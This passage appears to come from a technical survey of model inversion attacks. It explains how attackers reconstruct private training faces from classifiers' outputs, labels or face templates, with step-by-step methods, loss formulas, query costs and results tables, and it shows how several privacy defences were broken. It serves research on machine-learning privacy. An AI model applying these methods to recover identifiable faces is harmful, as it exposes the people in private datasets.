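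The target model assigned 91.2% of the synthetic method's reconstructions of handwritten digits to the right class, against 95.6% for a network trained on the target's real training data. The figures were 60.8% against 67.1% for CIFAR10, and 78.1% against 79.6% for photographs of skin lesions. Without the noisy copies, the synthetic method's scores fell to 81.6%, 53.7% and 61.5%.

The target model itself did the scoring, a weakness that led Zhang and colleagues to insist on a separate evaluation classifier. The lesion classifier has only two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. The method also relies on an image generator that can draw a class from its name, which works for a frog or a mole but not for a private person. An attacker could still generate strangers' faces to attack a face classifier, but the experiments don't test this.

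When the target model returns only labels, Ye and colleagues pick one of their generated images from the class and present it as the reconstruction. For the class "dog", this image shows a dog as the image generator renders it, and almost nothing in it comes from the private training data.

Every inversion network in this section is supervised in the sense that each training vector is paired with the image the network should return. *Supervised Model Inversion*, the method of *The Role of Class Information in Model Inversion Attacks* (2023), also uses the class labels of the public images. Its network learns from rounded confidence vectors, and an optimisation step then adjusts each reconstruction to fit the target's rounded output. The quality of the results depended more on which classes the public data contained than on how many there were. True labels helped, but the attack also worked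 without them.

### Inverting face templates

Face recognition has become the main use for inversion networks. A modern recogniser compares photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of people. Its extractor network turns each photograph into a template, typically a list of 512 numbers, and two photographs match if their templates are similar enough. Systems store templates instead of photographs partly because privacy law requires keeping as little personal data as possible.

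A template is a better starting point for an attacker than a confidence vector. The extractor is trained to distinguish even people it has never seen, so a template describes a face by features that apply to anyone, while a confidence vector only measures how well the face matches each of a fixed set of people.

Some template inverters are decoders that build the image directly, as Yang and colleagues' network does. Others map the template to a latent vector of a ready-made StyleGAN3 generator, which makes the output realistic. Most also add a template loss, which runs the reconstruction through an extractor and penalises any difference from the original template. This discourages averaged faces, because a blend of two people's faces usually has a template that matches neither well.

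*LBFTI* is a decoder with separate parts for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, plus one that assembles the face. It was trained on the 70,000 images of FFHQ to invert templates from ArcFace, a widely used extractor. The table shows the percentage of reconstructions from the test collection LFW that the recogniser accepted, at a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of faces that don't match. *GMoE-FTI* is the source of the figures for its own mixture network and for DSCasConv, an earlier decoder.

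| Inverter | Type | Against the original photograph | Against other photographs of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3 | Maps to StyleGAN3 | 99.8 | 69.8 |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | Maps to StyleGAN3 | 98.8 | 66.0 |
| CLIP-FTI | Maps to StyleGAN3 | 99.2 | 62.8 |
| DSCasConv | Decoder | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| LBFTI | Decoder | 99.9 | 95.1 |
| GMoE-FTI | Maps to StyleGAN3 | 99.2 | 57.2 |

The last column is more informative because it measures whether the image matches other pictures of the same person, which requires the face itself to be right. Nearly every inverter produces an image that matches the photograph it came from, but that match may depend on incidental details of the photograph.

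*LBFTI* reports a large lead over earlier inverters, but its comparison leaves out DSCasConv. Six months later the same research group measured DSCasConv at 98.4%, three points above LBFTI. The other three inverters have almost identical scores in both papers, so the papers probably used the same test. LBFTI's faces may still look more like the originals, since 85% of the participants in its survey found them closer than those of the other methods. On AgeDB, a collection with large age differences between pictures of the same person, LBFTI's score against other photographs dropped to 33%, and the three StyleGAN3 inverters scored 21% to 24%.

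*LBFTI* assumes that the attacker has no access to the extractor's internals. Its template loss seems to contradict this, since training on it by gradient descent requires backpropagation through the extractor. A surrogate extractor could be used for this instead, but the paper doesn't describe one.

An attacker also has to know which extractor made the templates. *GMoE-FTI* took four inverters trained on ArcFace templates and tested them on other extractors' templates. Their success fell to about 1%, which is chance level at a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers. This happens because the 512 numbers in a template have no fixed meaning. Two extractors can agree perfectly about who is who and still arrange the numbers completely differently.

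The mixture network in *GMoE-FTI* combines the outputs of five small networks, trained on templates from five different extractors, using weights from a sixth network. At the 1% threshold, its reconstructions for six extractors not used in training matched the original photograph 35% to 47% of the time and other photographs of the same person 19% to 21% of the time. It scores lower on ArcFace than any of the five small networks.

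The result on unfamiliar extractors is hard to explain. Each of the five small networks scored about 1% on those templates by itself, so none seems to recover any identity information that the others could build on. The joint fine-tuning may have given the combined network an ability that none of the five had alone, but the claim needs independent replication.

Identity is much harder to recover from general-purpose image encoders than from face recognition networks such as ArcFace. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, ran four inversion attacks on the outputs of five networks. Reconstructions from ArcFace's outputs passed face verification 67% to 100% of the time. The rate was at or near zero for CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, which companies use to search for similar or copied images. But a simple linear test on CLIP's outputs could match 16% to 20% of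 same-person pairs on CelebA while wrongly accepting about one stranger in 10,000. George and colleagues warn that a failed inversion doesn't prove privacy, because success depends on the attacker's generator and computing budget.

### Defences that only looked safe

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a case where that warning applied. Some face recognition systems send the server a scrambled version of the photograph that a machine can match but a person can't recognise. PartialFace removes the coarse visual content and shuffles the rest. MinusFace subtracts everything a network can easily reconstruct and shuffles the remainder. The papers that introduced these systems tested them against a U-Net, an inversion network that maps one image to another, and reported that it produced only blurred faces.

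Guo and colleagues repeated the test with two changes. They gave the U-Net instance normalisation, which rescales its internal signals for each image, and replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They scored the results with Face++, a commercial face verification service, at its strictest threshold. The table shows the percentage of reconstructed faces that Face++ accepted as the original person.

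| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, original training | 0.0 | 0.8 | not reported |
| U-Net, improved training | 99.8 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| FaceLinkGen | 98.0 | 99.4 | 81.0 |

Both defences had seemed to work only because the inversion network was undertrained. With the normalisation but the old optimiser, rough facial shapes appeared early and became clearer with training, but the details stayed hard to recognise. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that the scrambling protects the face. The scrambled versions still contain nearly all of the original photograph, and few photographs could share one, so blurring from averaging was never the obstacle.

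The same doubt applies to other weak results from inversion networks. Han and colleagues' 4% to 11% might also rise with a better optimiser or longer training, although squared error would still limit how sharp the faces can be.

DecoyFace resisted the improved U-Net for a different reason. It replaces the content that a reconstruction network would use with another person's face, so the U-Net draws the wrong person. Guo and colleagues therefore stopped trying to reconstruct the original pixels and trained a face recogniser to turn the protected version back into an ordinary ArcFace template. They passed the template to Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from it. The resulting picture has a new pose and expression, but Face++ accepted it as the right person 81% of the time and Amazon's service 75%. Guo and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of DecoyFace because its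 code was not public, though their version came close to the original on the measures they checked.

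## Generators trained on labels the target model assigns

An attacker can use the target model's outputs on public images to train a generator that produces a sharp face, and a different one on each draw, whereas an inversion network returns one blurred average for each output it receives. The generator is class-conditional, meaning that it takes a class label along with the latent vector and learns to produce images that fit the label. The target model supplies the labels by assigning each stranger in the public data to one of the private people. Researchers call these pseudo-labels. They are all wrong, since the public data show none of the private people, but the generator learns from them which faces the target model associates with each private person. This training does much of the search before the attack on any one person begins.

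### PLG-MI: thirty strangers for each person

PLG-MI, the attack in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, needs white-box access.

1. The attacker runs every public image through the target model. For each private person, the attacker ranks the images by their score for that person and keeps the top 30. With 1,000 private people, this gives 30,000 labelled images, some of which may appear under several names.
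2. The attacker trains a conditional GAN on these images. The discriminator judges whether an image looks real and fits its label.
3. To attack one person, the attacker fixes the label and searches only over the latent vector. The search uses the max-margin loss, averaged over two randomly altered copies of the image, and runs for 600 steps from each of five random starts.

In the second step, the generator minimises

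$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z,\tilde y),\tilde y)\big] + \alpha\, L_{MM}\big(T(A(G(z,\tilde y))),\tilde y\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the pseudo-label, $A$ a random alteration such as a crop or rotation, $T$ the target model and $\alpha = 0.2$. The first term rewards images that pass the discriminator. The second rewards images that the target model itself assigns to the requested person, so the attacker needs the target's gradients during training as well as during the search. KED-MI also used the target's outputs in training, but only the discriminator learned from them directly, and its latent space mixed all the private people together.

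Ranking the images separately for each person guarantees everyone 30 examples. If the attacker took only the top label for each image, a few people would get most of the images. Changing the number of examples per person had no significant effect on the results.

Li, Hao and colleagues later reran PLG-MI and KED-MI as baselines in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024). The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for classifiers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA.

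| Public data | Target model | KED-MI (original paper) | PLG-MI (original paper) | KED-MI (rerun) | PLG-MI (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | VGG16 | 63 | 97 | 63.1 | 97.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 74 | 100 | 68.5 | 99.7 |
| CelebA | face.evoLVe | 74 | 99 | 75.0 | 99.7 |
| FFHQ | VGG16 | 34 | 89 | 33.9 | 87.1 |
| FFHQ | ResNet-152 | – | – | 44.6 | 96.7 |
| FFHQ | face.evoLVe | 47 | 95 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
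| FaceScrub | VGG16 | 5 | 55 | 39.1 | 83.0 |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 15 | 68 | 52.3 | 96.7 |
| FaceScrub | face.evoLVe | 9 | 57 | 46.1 | 91.9 |

The table omits the original figures for ResNet-152 with FFHQ because they match the CelebA figures exactly, including the KNN distances, and are almost certainly a copying error.

The rerun confirms the gain. When the public data come from FFHQ, PLG-MI loses little accuracy, while KED-MI loses a third to a half. The FaceScrub results differ much more between the two papers, probably because the photographs were prepared differently. Li, Hao and colleagues used a cleaned and aligned version of FaceScrub, and alignment had already made a large difference to GMI.

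An attacker can train a generator against one classifier and reuse it against others that recognize the same people. With FaceScrub as public data, a generator trained with VGG16's labels and gradients reached 81% against ResNet-152, compared with 68% for one trained with ResNet-152 itself and 12% for KED-MI.

The method also works on chest X-rays. The target model distinguished 14 diseases, and the public data were 20,000 scans with no finding. PLG-MI scored 82% and KED-MI 71%.

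### Why labels on strangers carry information

The features a classifier uses to recognise people in its private training data also respond to strangers. If the victim is a young white man with blond hair, the public images that score highest for him will mostly show white people with blond hair. In PLG-MI's examples, the top-scoring stranger usually shared the victim's gender, hair colour and skin tone but was clearly someone else. The generator learns these shared traits from the labels, and the latent search has to find the victim's other traits.

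If the target model labels a stranger's photograph as person $k$ out of 1,000, the attacker learns that the logit for $k$ is higher than each of the other 999, even if the model returns only the label. A single query therefore gives the attacker 999 inequalities about the classifier's weights. A network trained to reproduce many such labels has to satisfy most of these inequalities, so it learns to divide faces among the private people roughly as the target model does.

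However, a label shows only which person in the private data is the closest match, not how close the match is. *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4, which tends to label a 7 or a 9 as a 1. A generator trained on such images could learn the upright stroke of a 1 along with parts of a 7 or 9 that don't belong in a 1. PLG-MI scored 60% on a digit test of this kind, against 29% for KED-MI and 3% for GMI.

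### LOKT: turning a label-only attack into a white-box one

PLG-MI needs the target model's scores for ranking and its gradients for training. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), from the same team as LOMMA, introduces LOKT, an attack that needs neither. LOKT trains surrogate models on labels the target assigns, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogates.

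Public images labelled by the target model have the same class imbalance that SMILE had to correct, which is a problem when a surrogate is trained on them directly. KED-MI scored only 5.9% against such a surrogate, and adding altered copies of the images to even out the classes raised this to 9.6%.

LOKT instead labels generated images, of which the attacker can make as many as needed. Its GAN, called T-ACGAN, has a discriminator $D$ with an additional classifier head $C$ that predicts which private person an image shows. Each round of training works as follows:

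1. The generator receives a random latent vector $z$ and a requested label $y$, and makes an image $x = G(z, y)$.
2. The attacker submits $x$ to the target model, which returns a label $\tilde y$. Early in training this is almost never the requested one.
3. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from public ones, and $C$ learns to predict $\tilde y$, the label the target model actually gave.
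4. The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to make $C$ predict the requested label $y$.

The generator's gradient passes through the attacker's own model $C$, so the target model only has to supply labels. Public images, which need no labels, help the discriminator recognise real photographs. As $C$ improves, the generator gets better at producing images of the requested person, which gives $C$ more examples of people who were rare at first. KED-MI scored 42.1% when run against the finished $C$.

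For the full attack, the attacker generates 500 images for each person, labels them with the target model, and trains three DenseNet surrogates on the labelled images. The attacker then runs PLG-MI's search on all three surrogates, with T-ACGAN as the generator. The table compares LOKT with BREP-MI, the label-only search that follows the decision boundary. It also includes PLG-MI with full access to the target model, to show how much accuracy is lost when the attacker sees only labels. All figures are attack accuracy in per cent, and the target model is face.evoLVe unless stated otherwise.

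| Private data | Public data | BREP-MI | LOKT | PLG-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.9 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| CelebA (ResNet-152) | CelebA | 71.5 | 92.1 | 100 |
| CelebA (VGG16) | CelebA | 57.4 | 87.3 | 97.0 |
| CelebA (with BiDO defence) | CelebA | 37.4 | 60.7 | 87.5 |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2 | 58.6 | 92.5 |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6 | 80.0 | 99.6 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0 | 62.1 | 95.0 |
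| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3 | 53.7 | 89.1 |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8 | 94.4 | 100 |

LOKT beats BREP-MI by 16 to 30 points. The lead doesn't come from a better generator, because LOKT scored 93.2% against face.evoLVe with the same architecture as BREP-MI. On CelebA with no defence, LOKT is 5 to 10 points behind the white-box attack when the public data are also from CelebA, and 33 points behind when they are from FFHQ. Hiding the scores therefore protects people more when the attacker's public data are a poor match.

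Surrogates trained only on labels can still guide a search for images that the target model classifies with high confidence. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that when a surrogate gave an image a probability above 0.9, the target model was usually confident about it too. They attribute this to networks learning common patterns before exceptions. The surrogate first fits images that clearly show a person's typical features, and the target model tends to be confident about those images as well.

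LOKT's weakness is that it needs many queries. It used 12.66 million in the CelebA tests, nearly all of them during the GAN's training. At a tenth of a cent per query, they would cost about $12,700. BREP-MI used about 18 million, or 60,000 for each of the 300 people attacked, including the search for each person's starting face.

LOKT uses the same number of queries however many people the attacker targets. At these rates, it needs fewer queries than BREP-MI only above roughly 210 victims, and it needs about 200 times as many for a single victim.

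### Generating directly from the label

Liu, Wang and colleagues also need only labels, but use no surrogate or search. Their generator is a conditional diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the random noise that has been added to an image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

The attacker labels every public image once with the target model and trains the network with these labels as an extra input. In a tenth of the training examples, the attacker leaves the label out, so the network also learns to denoise faces in general. When generating a face for label $l$, the attacker combines the two predictions:

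$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon(x_t, t, l) - \omega\,\varepsilon(x_t, t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\omega$ is the guidance strength. At the default $\omega = 4$, the formula strongly exaggerates whatever distinguishes the label's faces from faces in general. Raising $\omega$ from 1 to 8 increased accuracy from 34% to 58% but made the images less realistic.

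The attacker then generates many candidates, randomly crops and flips each one, and keeps those that the target model labels correctly most often. PPA selects its final images the same way, but uses scores instead of labels.

The target model distinguished the 530 people in FaceScrub, and the public data were about 196,000 CelebA photographs of other people. Training therefore took about 196,000 queries, roughly 1/65 of LOKT's total, and selection took some additional queries. The table gives the results.

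| Attack | Access | Attack accuracy (%) | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion network fed a single 1 | Labels | 4.3 | 1,383 |
| GMI | White-box | 30.8 | 1,108 |
| PLG-MI's generator | White-box | 56.2 | 1,044 |
| Conditional diffusion | Labels | 56.1 | 959 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues matched PLG-MI's generator without using gradients, but they didn't test the full PLG-MI attack. They trained that generator on all the public images instead of the top 30 per person and skipped the latent search, so the result shows that the two generators are about equally good. They didn't compare their attack with BREP-MI, the existing label-only search.

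Part of the score also comes from gamma correction, a standard brightness adjustment in which the attack raises each pixel value to the power 2.3. Without it, accuracy was 38%. The raw images were probably too pale, and a generator without that fault might not need the correction.

Adding photographs of 296 of the 530 victims to the public data did not help. Accuracy was 54.2%, slightly lower than without them. The added photographs were only 3% of the data, about 23 per person, while each label received about 380 images on average, so the generator still learned mainly from photographs of other people.

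Preparing the attack took up to about a week on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, with up to 300 passes through the public data at 33 minutes each.

### When no public face resembles the victim

All these methods depend on the public data containing faces that the target model associates with the victim. Public data often lacks such faces when the classifier covers thousands of people, as the test of SMILE on 8,631 people showed. Li and colleagues found that a generator trained on more varied faces spread the labels more evenly, while a more powerful generator trained on the same faces hardly helped.

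PLG-MI ranks images by score and takes the top 30 for each person, so it always has 30 images to learn from. For a person with an unusual face, even the top 30 may show strangers who look little like them, and the generator will then learn misleading features. The target model's gradients have to correct these errors during training and search.

The conditional diffusion attack has no such safeguard. If the target model assigns no public image to a label, the network is never trained on that label, and asking for it would produce a face unrelated to the victim. Accuracy generally rose with the number of images per label and reached 68% for people with more than 750 images. People whom the target model recognised poorly also tended to receive fewer images. For one person whose test photographs the model always misclassified, the best generated face kept its label in only 38% of the random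 alterations.

LOKT can generate the missing examples itself if the target model occasionally assigns the rare label to a generated image. Without any such image, $C$ can't learn the label or steer the generator toward it. LOKT still reached high accuracy with 1,000 people, the largest number in its tests, but a classifier with 8,631 would be much harder to attack.

Another remedy is to improve the generator during the attack. PPDG-MI (2024), a white-box method, keeps the reconstructions on which the target model's predictions are most stable and fine-tunes the generator on them, so that it produces more similar faces. But if the first reconstructions are wrong, fine-tuning could reinforce the mistake.

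### Diffusion models with white-box access and without labels

Li, Hao and colleagues brought diffusion models to the white-box setting with Diff-MI. They noticed that PLG-MI's latent vectors drift away from the Gaussian distribution its generator was trained on, and that the faces get visibly worse as the search continues. Diff-MI first trains a conditional diffusion model on the top-ranked public images, as PLG-MI does with its GAN. It then generates images, passes them through the target model, and uses the loss to adjust the label input and five of the network's layers. It leaves the other layers fixed because adjusting all of them destroyed the network's ability to remove noise.

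The search changes the image itself instead of a latent vector. At each step, the attacker adds noise to the current image and measures how well the diffusion model predicts that noise for the victim's label. A large error means the image looks unlike the faces under that label, so the attack uses this error as the prior loss. The identity loss is a version of the max-margin loss that compares the victim's class with several of the closest competing classes instead of one.

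Diff-MI's attack accuracy was 0.5 to 9 points lower than PLG-MI's in all nine tests on CelebA classifiers. Its images were more realistic, with an FID about 20% lower on average, and the successful ones were closer to the private photographs. On larger images, its accuracy was 91.4%, against 77.3% for PPA. These accuracy figures should be treated with some caution, because Diff-MI finishes with projected gradient descent on the image, a standard way to make adversarial examples.

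*DiffMI* (2025), an unrelated attack with nearly the same name, requires no training for each target. It takes a pretrained diffusion model that does not use labels and adjusts its latent vectors until the generated face matches a stored template. Face recognisers that output templates have no fixed list of people, so pseudo-labels would be of little use. The attack beat earlier training-free attacks and came close to those that require training, including against recognisers designed to resist inversion. It avoids the days of training that a label-conditioned diffusion model requires, but the attacker must first obtain the victim's template.

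## Adding adversarial examples to the inversion network's training data

A label-conditioned generator produces a typical face for each person. An attacker who wants to reconstruct the particular photograph behind a confidence vector still needs an inversion network, but these networks produce blurred images, and classifiers seldom recognise the people in them. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Shuai Zhou and colleagues tried to raise attack accuracy, the rate at which a classifier recognises the reconstructed person, by training the network with a semantic loss based on the class of each reconstruction and with adversarial examples. The attacker needs no better access to the target model and no more public data.

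### Why squared error neglects the class

Adversarial examples show that two images can differ very little in squared error and still get different labels. If a private photograph lies near a decision boundary, many of the images close to it lie on the other side. When an inversion network is trained only to minimise squared error, its loss does not penalise a reconstruction for being on the wrong side of the boundary.

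Zhou's team also argues that most of the squared error comes from content that doesn't determine the class. The idea builds on *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), by a different group from the one that built the 2019 inversion network. An autoencoder $G$ compresses an image $x$ and rebuilds it as $G(x)$, while a classifier learns to predict the class from the remainder, $x - G(x)$. The two train together with competing objectives. As a result, $G(x)$ contains most of the colours, lighting and background, and the remainder contains sparse details such as a dog's ears and nose. Zhou's team calls $G(x)$ the class-redundant part and the remainder the class-related part. The class-related part is mostly close to black, so its pixels vary less.

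The proof treats the pixels of the two parts as Gaussian, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ (redundant) and $\sigma_c^2$ (related), where $\sigma_r > \sigma_c$. Early in training, the network has learned the general spread of pixel values but not the value of each pixel, so its output resembles an independent draw from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two such draws is $2\sigma^2$. Suppose that each part has $K$ pixels and that the network can get $n$ of them exactly right, $n_r$ in the redundant part and $n_c$ in the related part. The total error is then

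$$E = 2(K - n_r)\,\sigma_r^2 + 2(K - n_c)\,\sigma_c^2 + C$$

where $C$ is a cross term that Zhou's team treats as constant. If $\sigma_r = 0.3$ and $\sigma_c = 0.1$, each correct redundant pixel lowers the error by 0.18 and each correct related pixel by only 0.02. The network does best by spending its whole budget on the redundant part.

The calculation by Zhou's team shows only that the network gets a larger share of the redundant pixels right. It doesn't prove their proposition that the redundant part ends up with the smaller error, which can be false even in their own model. For example, if each part has 1,000 pixels and a budget of 500 is all used on the redundant part, the remaining error is 500 × 0.18 = 90 in the redundant part and 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 in the related part.

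The Gaussian assumption does no harm, since any distribution with the same variance gives the same $2\sigma^2$. The fixed budget is a more doubtful assumption because confidence scores contain little information about the background, however much it varies. The network therefore could not use its budget there, even if that would lower the error most.

It is also uncertain whether images split cleanly into a class-related part and a redundant part. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier recognised 92.7% of images from the class-related part alone and 18.9% from the redundant part, as the argument requires. On a subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the pattern reversed, and the classifier recognised 11.2% from the class-related part and 65.3% from the redundant part. Neither dataset consists of faces or handwritten digits, the two kinds of image that Zhou's team attacked.

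The experiments support a weaker version of the diagnosis, that squared error poorly predicts whether a classifier will recognise the result. On MNIST handwritten digits, the new training method raised attack accuracy from 72.5% to 94.1%, while pixel error barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.887. The network also scored only 9% to 15% on FaceScrub with either of two other image similarity measures, PSNR (a logarithmic version of squared error) or SSIM (which compares local structure), until Zhou's team added the semantic loss.

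### The semantic loss

The semantic loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the reconstruction and the label of the original image. The target model gives a black-box attacker no gradient, so Zhou's team distils a surrogate $T'$ from the confidence vectors that the attacker has already collected to train the inversion network. This takes no extra queries. The public images show strangers, who have no correct label among the private people, so the target's whole confidence vector $T(x)$ serves as the label:

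$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(T'(\hat x),\, T(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of the public image $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the semantic loss. If the target gives a stranger's image a score of 0.6 for one private person and 0.4 for another, the semantic loss is lowest when the surrogate gives the reconstruction the same two scores. A blend of several strangers' faces minimises the squared error but will often get different scores. The template loss in face template inversion works similarly.

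Zhou's team argues that minimising this loss must improve the class-related part, because that part determines the label. This assumes the same clean split as before. The team also overlooks that the loss can be lowered by adding patterns that the surrogate responds to but that show nothing of the person.

The attacker can change the classifier in the semantic loss to suit the goal. For example, if the target model recognises emotions but the attacker wants to identify the person in the picture, the loss can use an identity classifier instead of an emotion classifier, or use both. Zhou's team proposes this but doesn't test it.

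### Perturbed images with new labels

Adversarial augmentation adds an altered copy of each public image to the training data. Zhou's team makes the copies with a variant of SimBA, a simple black-box method for producing adversarial examples:

1. The attacker submits a public image to the target model and notes the $k$ classes with the highest probabilities.
2. The attacker picks a random direction in pixel space and tries a small step each way along it. If a step lowers the average probability of those $k$ classes, the attacker keeps it.
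3. The attacker repeats this with new directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones so that the steps can't cancel out. The search succeeds when none of the original $k$ classes is among the top $k$ any more.
4. The attacker submits the altered image, records the new confidence vector, and adds the pair to the inversion network's training data.

An image's k-pseudo-label is the group of $k$ classes that the classifier rates most probable. Zhou's team gives the example of a classifier for ten people, numbered 0 to 9, that receives a stranger's photograph. Class 3 gets a probability of 0.3, classes 2 and 4 get 0.2 each, classes 0 and 1 get 0.1 each, and the other five get 0.02 each. The 3-pseudo-label is (2, 3, 4), and the goal of the search is to lower the average probability of these classes, which starts at 0.233. An altered image with the pseudo-label (0, 1, 7) counts as a success,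 but one with (0, 1, 4) does not, because class 4 was in the original group.

A single label would be too unstable for this purpose. When Zhou's team added harmless random noise to images of digits that the classifier had not learned, the top label changed for most of them, but the pseudo-labels hardly changed. A larger $k$ makes the pseudo-label more stable, but $k$ can be at most half the number of classes (2 for a classifier of five digits), because otherwise the new group of $k$ classes would always overlap the old one.

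The printed algorithm differs from this description by averaging the probabilities of the altered image's own top classes, which would push the target towards giving everyone equal scores. This is probably a misprint.

Adversarial augmentation adds altered images to the inversion network's training set and pairs each with the target model's output for that image, so the network learns that a small change to the image goes with a large change in the confidence vector. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, also adds altered images but keeps their original labels, so the classifier learns to ignore the alteration.

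Squared error alone would not teach the inversion network to reconstruct an image and its adversarial example differently. The two images are nearly identical, so the network could return their midpoint for both, despite their very different prediction vectors. Its squared error on each would be only a quarter of the perturbation's squared length. The semantic loss penalizes the midpoint because one image can't match two different sets of scores. Zhou's team found that adversarial augmentation gave no benefit without the semantic loss.

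They also offer a proof that the altered images add "diversity", which they define as how much the new data increase the training loss. Most of the increase comes from the semantic loss, so they conclude that the augmentation makes the network focus on the class. But randomly assigned labels would also raise the semantic loss, and they would teach the network nothing useful. The proof therefore doesn't show that the network will do better on private photographs.

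Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give better evidence that the new labels carry information in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took images from CIFAR-10, chose a class at random for each, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. The labels look wrong to people, yet a new classifier trained on these pairs did well on ordinary test images. The alterations must therefore contain features that distinguish the classes, though people can't see them. This makes it plausible that an inversion network could learn something from altered images. It also suggests that the gain might appear more in how a classifier labels the reconstructions than in how closely they resemble the target to a human viewer.

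### What each change adds

For FaceScrub, the target model was trained on photographs of 100 people, and the attacker had photographs of 100 others. For MNIST, the target was trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had images of 5 to 9. The targets were small convolutional networks with three or four layers, the surrogate was a ResNet-18, and a VGG-11 trained on the private data scored the reconstructions. The table gives the results with $\lambda = 0.01$.

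| Training of the inversion network | FaceScrub accuracy (%) | FaceScrub pixel error | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 12.4 | 0.203 | 72.5 | 0.882 |
| With the semantic loss | 20.4 | 0.211 | 90.4 | 0.885 |
| With the semantic loss and adversarial examples | 31.7 | 0.240 | 94.1 | 0.887 |

On MNIST, the semantic loss accounts for most of the gain. The plain network tended to turn a 3 into something like an 8, a digit in its training data, while the new one drew a recognisable 3 even though its training data contained no 3s. On FaceScrub, the adversarial examples add more than the semantic loss, but they also cause most of the rise in pixel error. Even with both changes, the evaluation classifier rejects two out of three faces.

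A smaller $\lambda$ trades accuracy for pixel error. At 0.001, the full method scored 25.4% on FaceScrub, with an error of 0.217.

The experiment did not test randomly altered images, so it is unclear how much the adversarial search itself contributes. Ye and colleagues also improved reconstructions by adding noisy copies to their synthetic images, an improvement they attribute to more varied training data. Since random noise often changes the target's top label for a stranger, it might provide much of the same information with far less computation.

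### The effect of the evaluation classifier

Zhou's team repeated the FaceScrub test with a ResNet-18 as the target and with three evaluation classifiers. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent. Rows without a surrogate give results for the plain squared-error network.

| Target model | Surrogate | Scored by 4-layer network | Scored by ResNet-18 | Scored by VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network | none | 7.4 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
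| 4-layer network | ResNet-18 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 31.8 |
| 4-layer network | 4-layer network | 65.7 | 51.9 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 5.8 | 16.9 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 4-layer network | 16.0 | 57.3 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 12.3 | 75.7 | 15.2 |

The new method beats the plain network in every comparison, but for a given target and evaluation classifier, it always scores higher when the surrogate and the evaluation classifier share an architecture. The inversion network is trained to produce images that the surrogate classifies correctly, and a classifier of the same design probably relies on similar features. The difference can be large, as in the last row, where the same images score 75.7% on one classifier and 15.2% on another.

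VGG-11 is the fairest evaluation classifier because no surrogate shares its architecture. With it, the method raises accuracy by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, to between 15% and 32%. Results for latent searches also depend on the evaluation classifier. Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructions at 43.0% with an ordinary classifier and 90.1% with an adversarially trained one.

A later paper by the same lead author, *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024), makes the gain harder to interpret. It tested the plain squared-error attack in nearly the same setting, with 100 private and 100 public people from FaceScrub and a small convolutional target. The attack scored 32.3% on FaceScrub and 94.8% on MNIST, about what the full method had scored in 2023.

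The pixel errors were 0.208 on FaceScrub and 0.884 on MNIST, almost the same as for the plain network in 2023, so the reconstructions were probably about as good. The difference in attack accuracy more likely comes from the classifier used for scoring. The 2024 paper defines attack accuracy by whether "the classifier" still recognises the reconstruction, which could mean the target model itself. Another of its tables lists 80.1% for the undefended MNIST attack, with an identical pixel error. If the scoring is responsible, the choice of classifier changes the FaceScrub result by about 20 points, as much as both changes to the training together.

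The tests also leave out harder conditions. The private and public faces come from the same collection, and the largest target is a ResNet-18 that distinguishes 100 people, whereas many of the latent searches in earlier sections attacked a ResNet-152 trained on 1,000.

### Queries, settings and time

Each round of the search takes one or two queries, so 200 rounds can take up to 400 queries per image, or 4 million for 10,000 public images. The plain network would need only 10,000. Zhou's team therefore also ran the search on the surrogate, which the attacker can query freely. The table compares the two approaches on FaceScrub. An example succeeds if it changes the pseudo-label as required, and all figures are percentages.

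| Maximum rounds | Step size | Successful examples, made on target | Attack accuracy | Successful examples, made on surrogate | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 79.9 | 32.9 | 69.2 | 31.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 81.7 | 34.9 | 71.6 | 33.3 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 89.8 | 33.0 | 85.1 | 26.9 |
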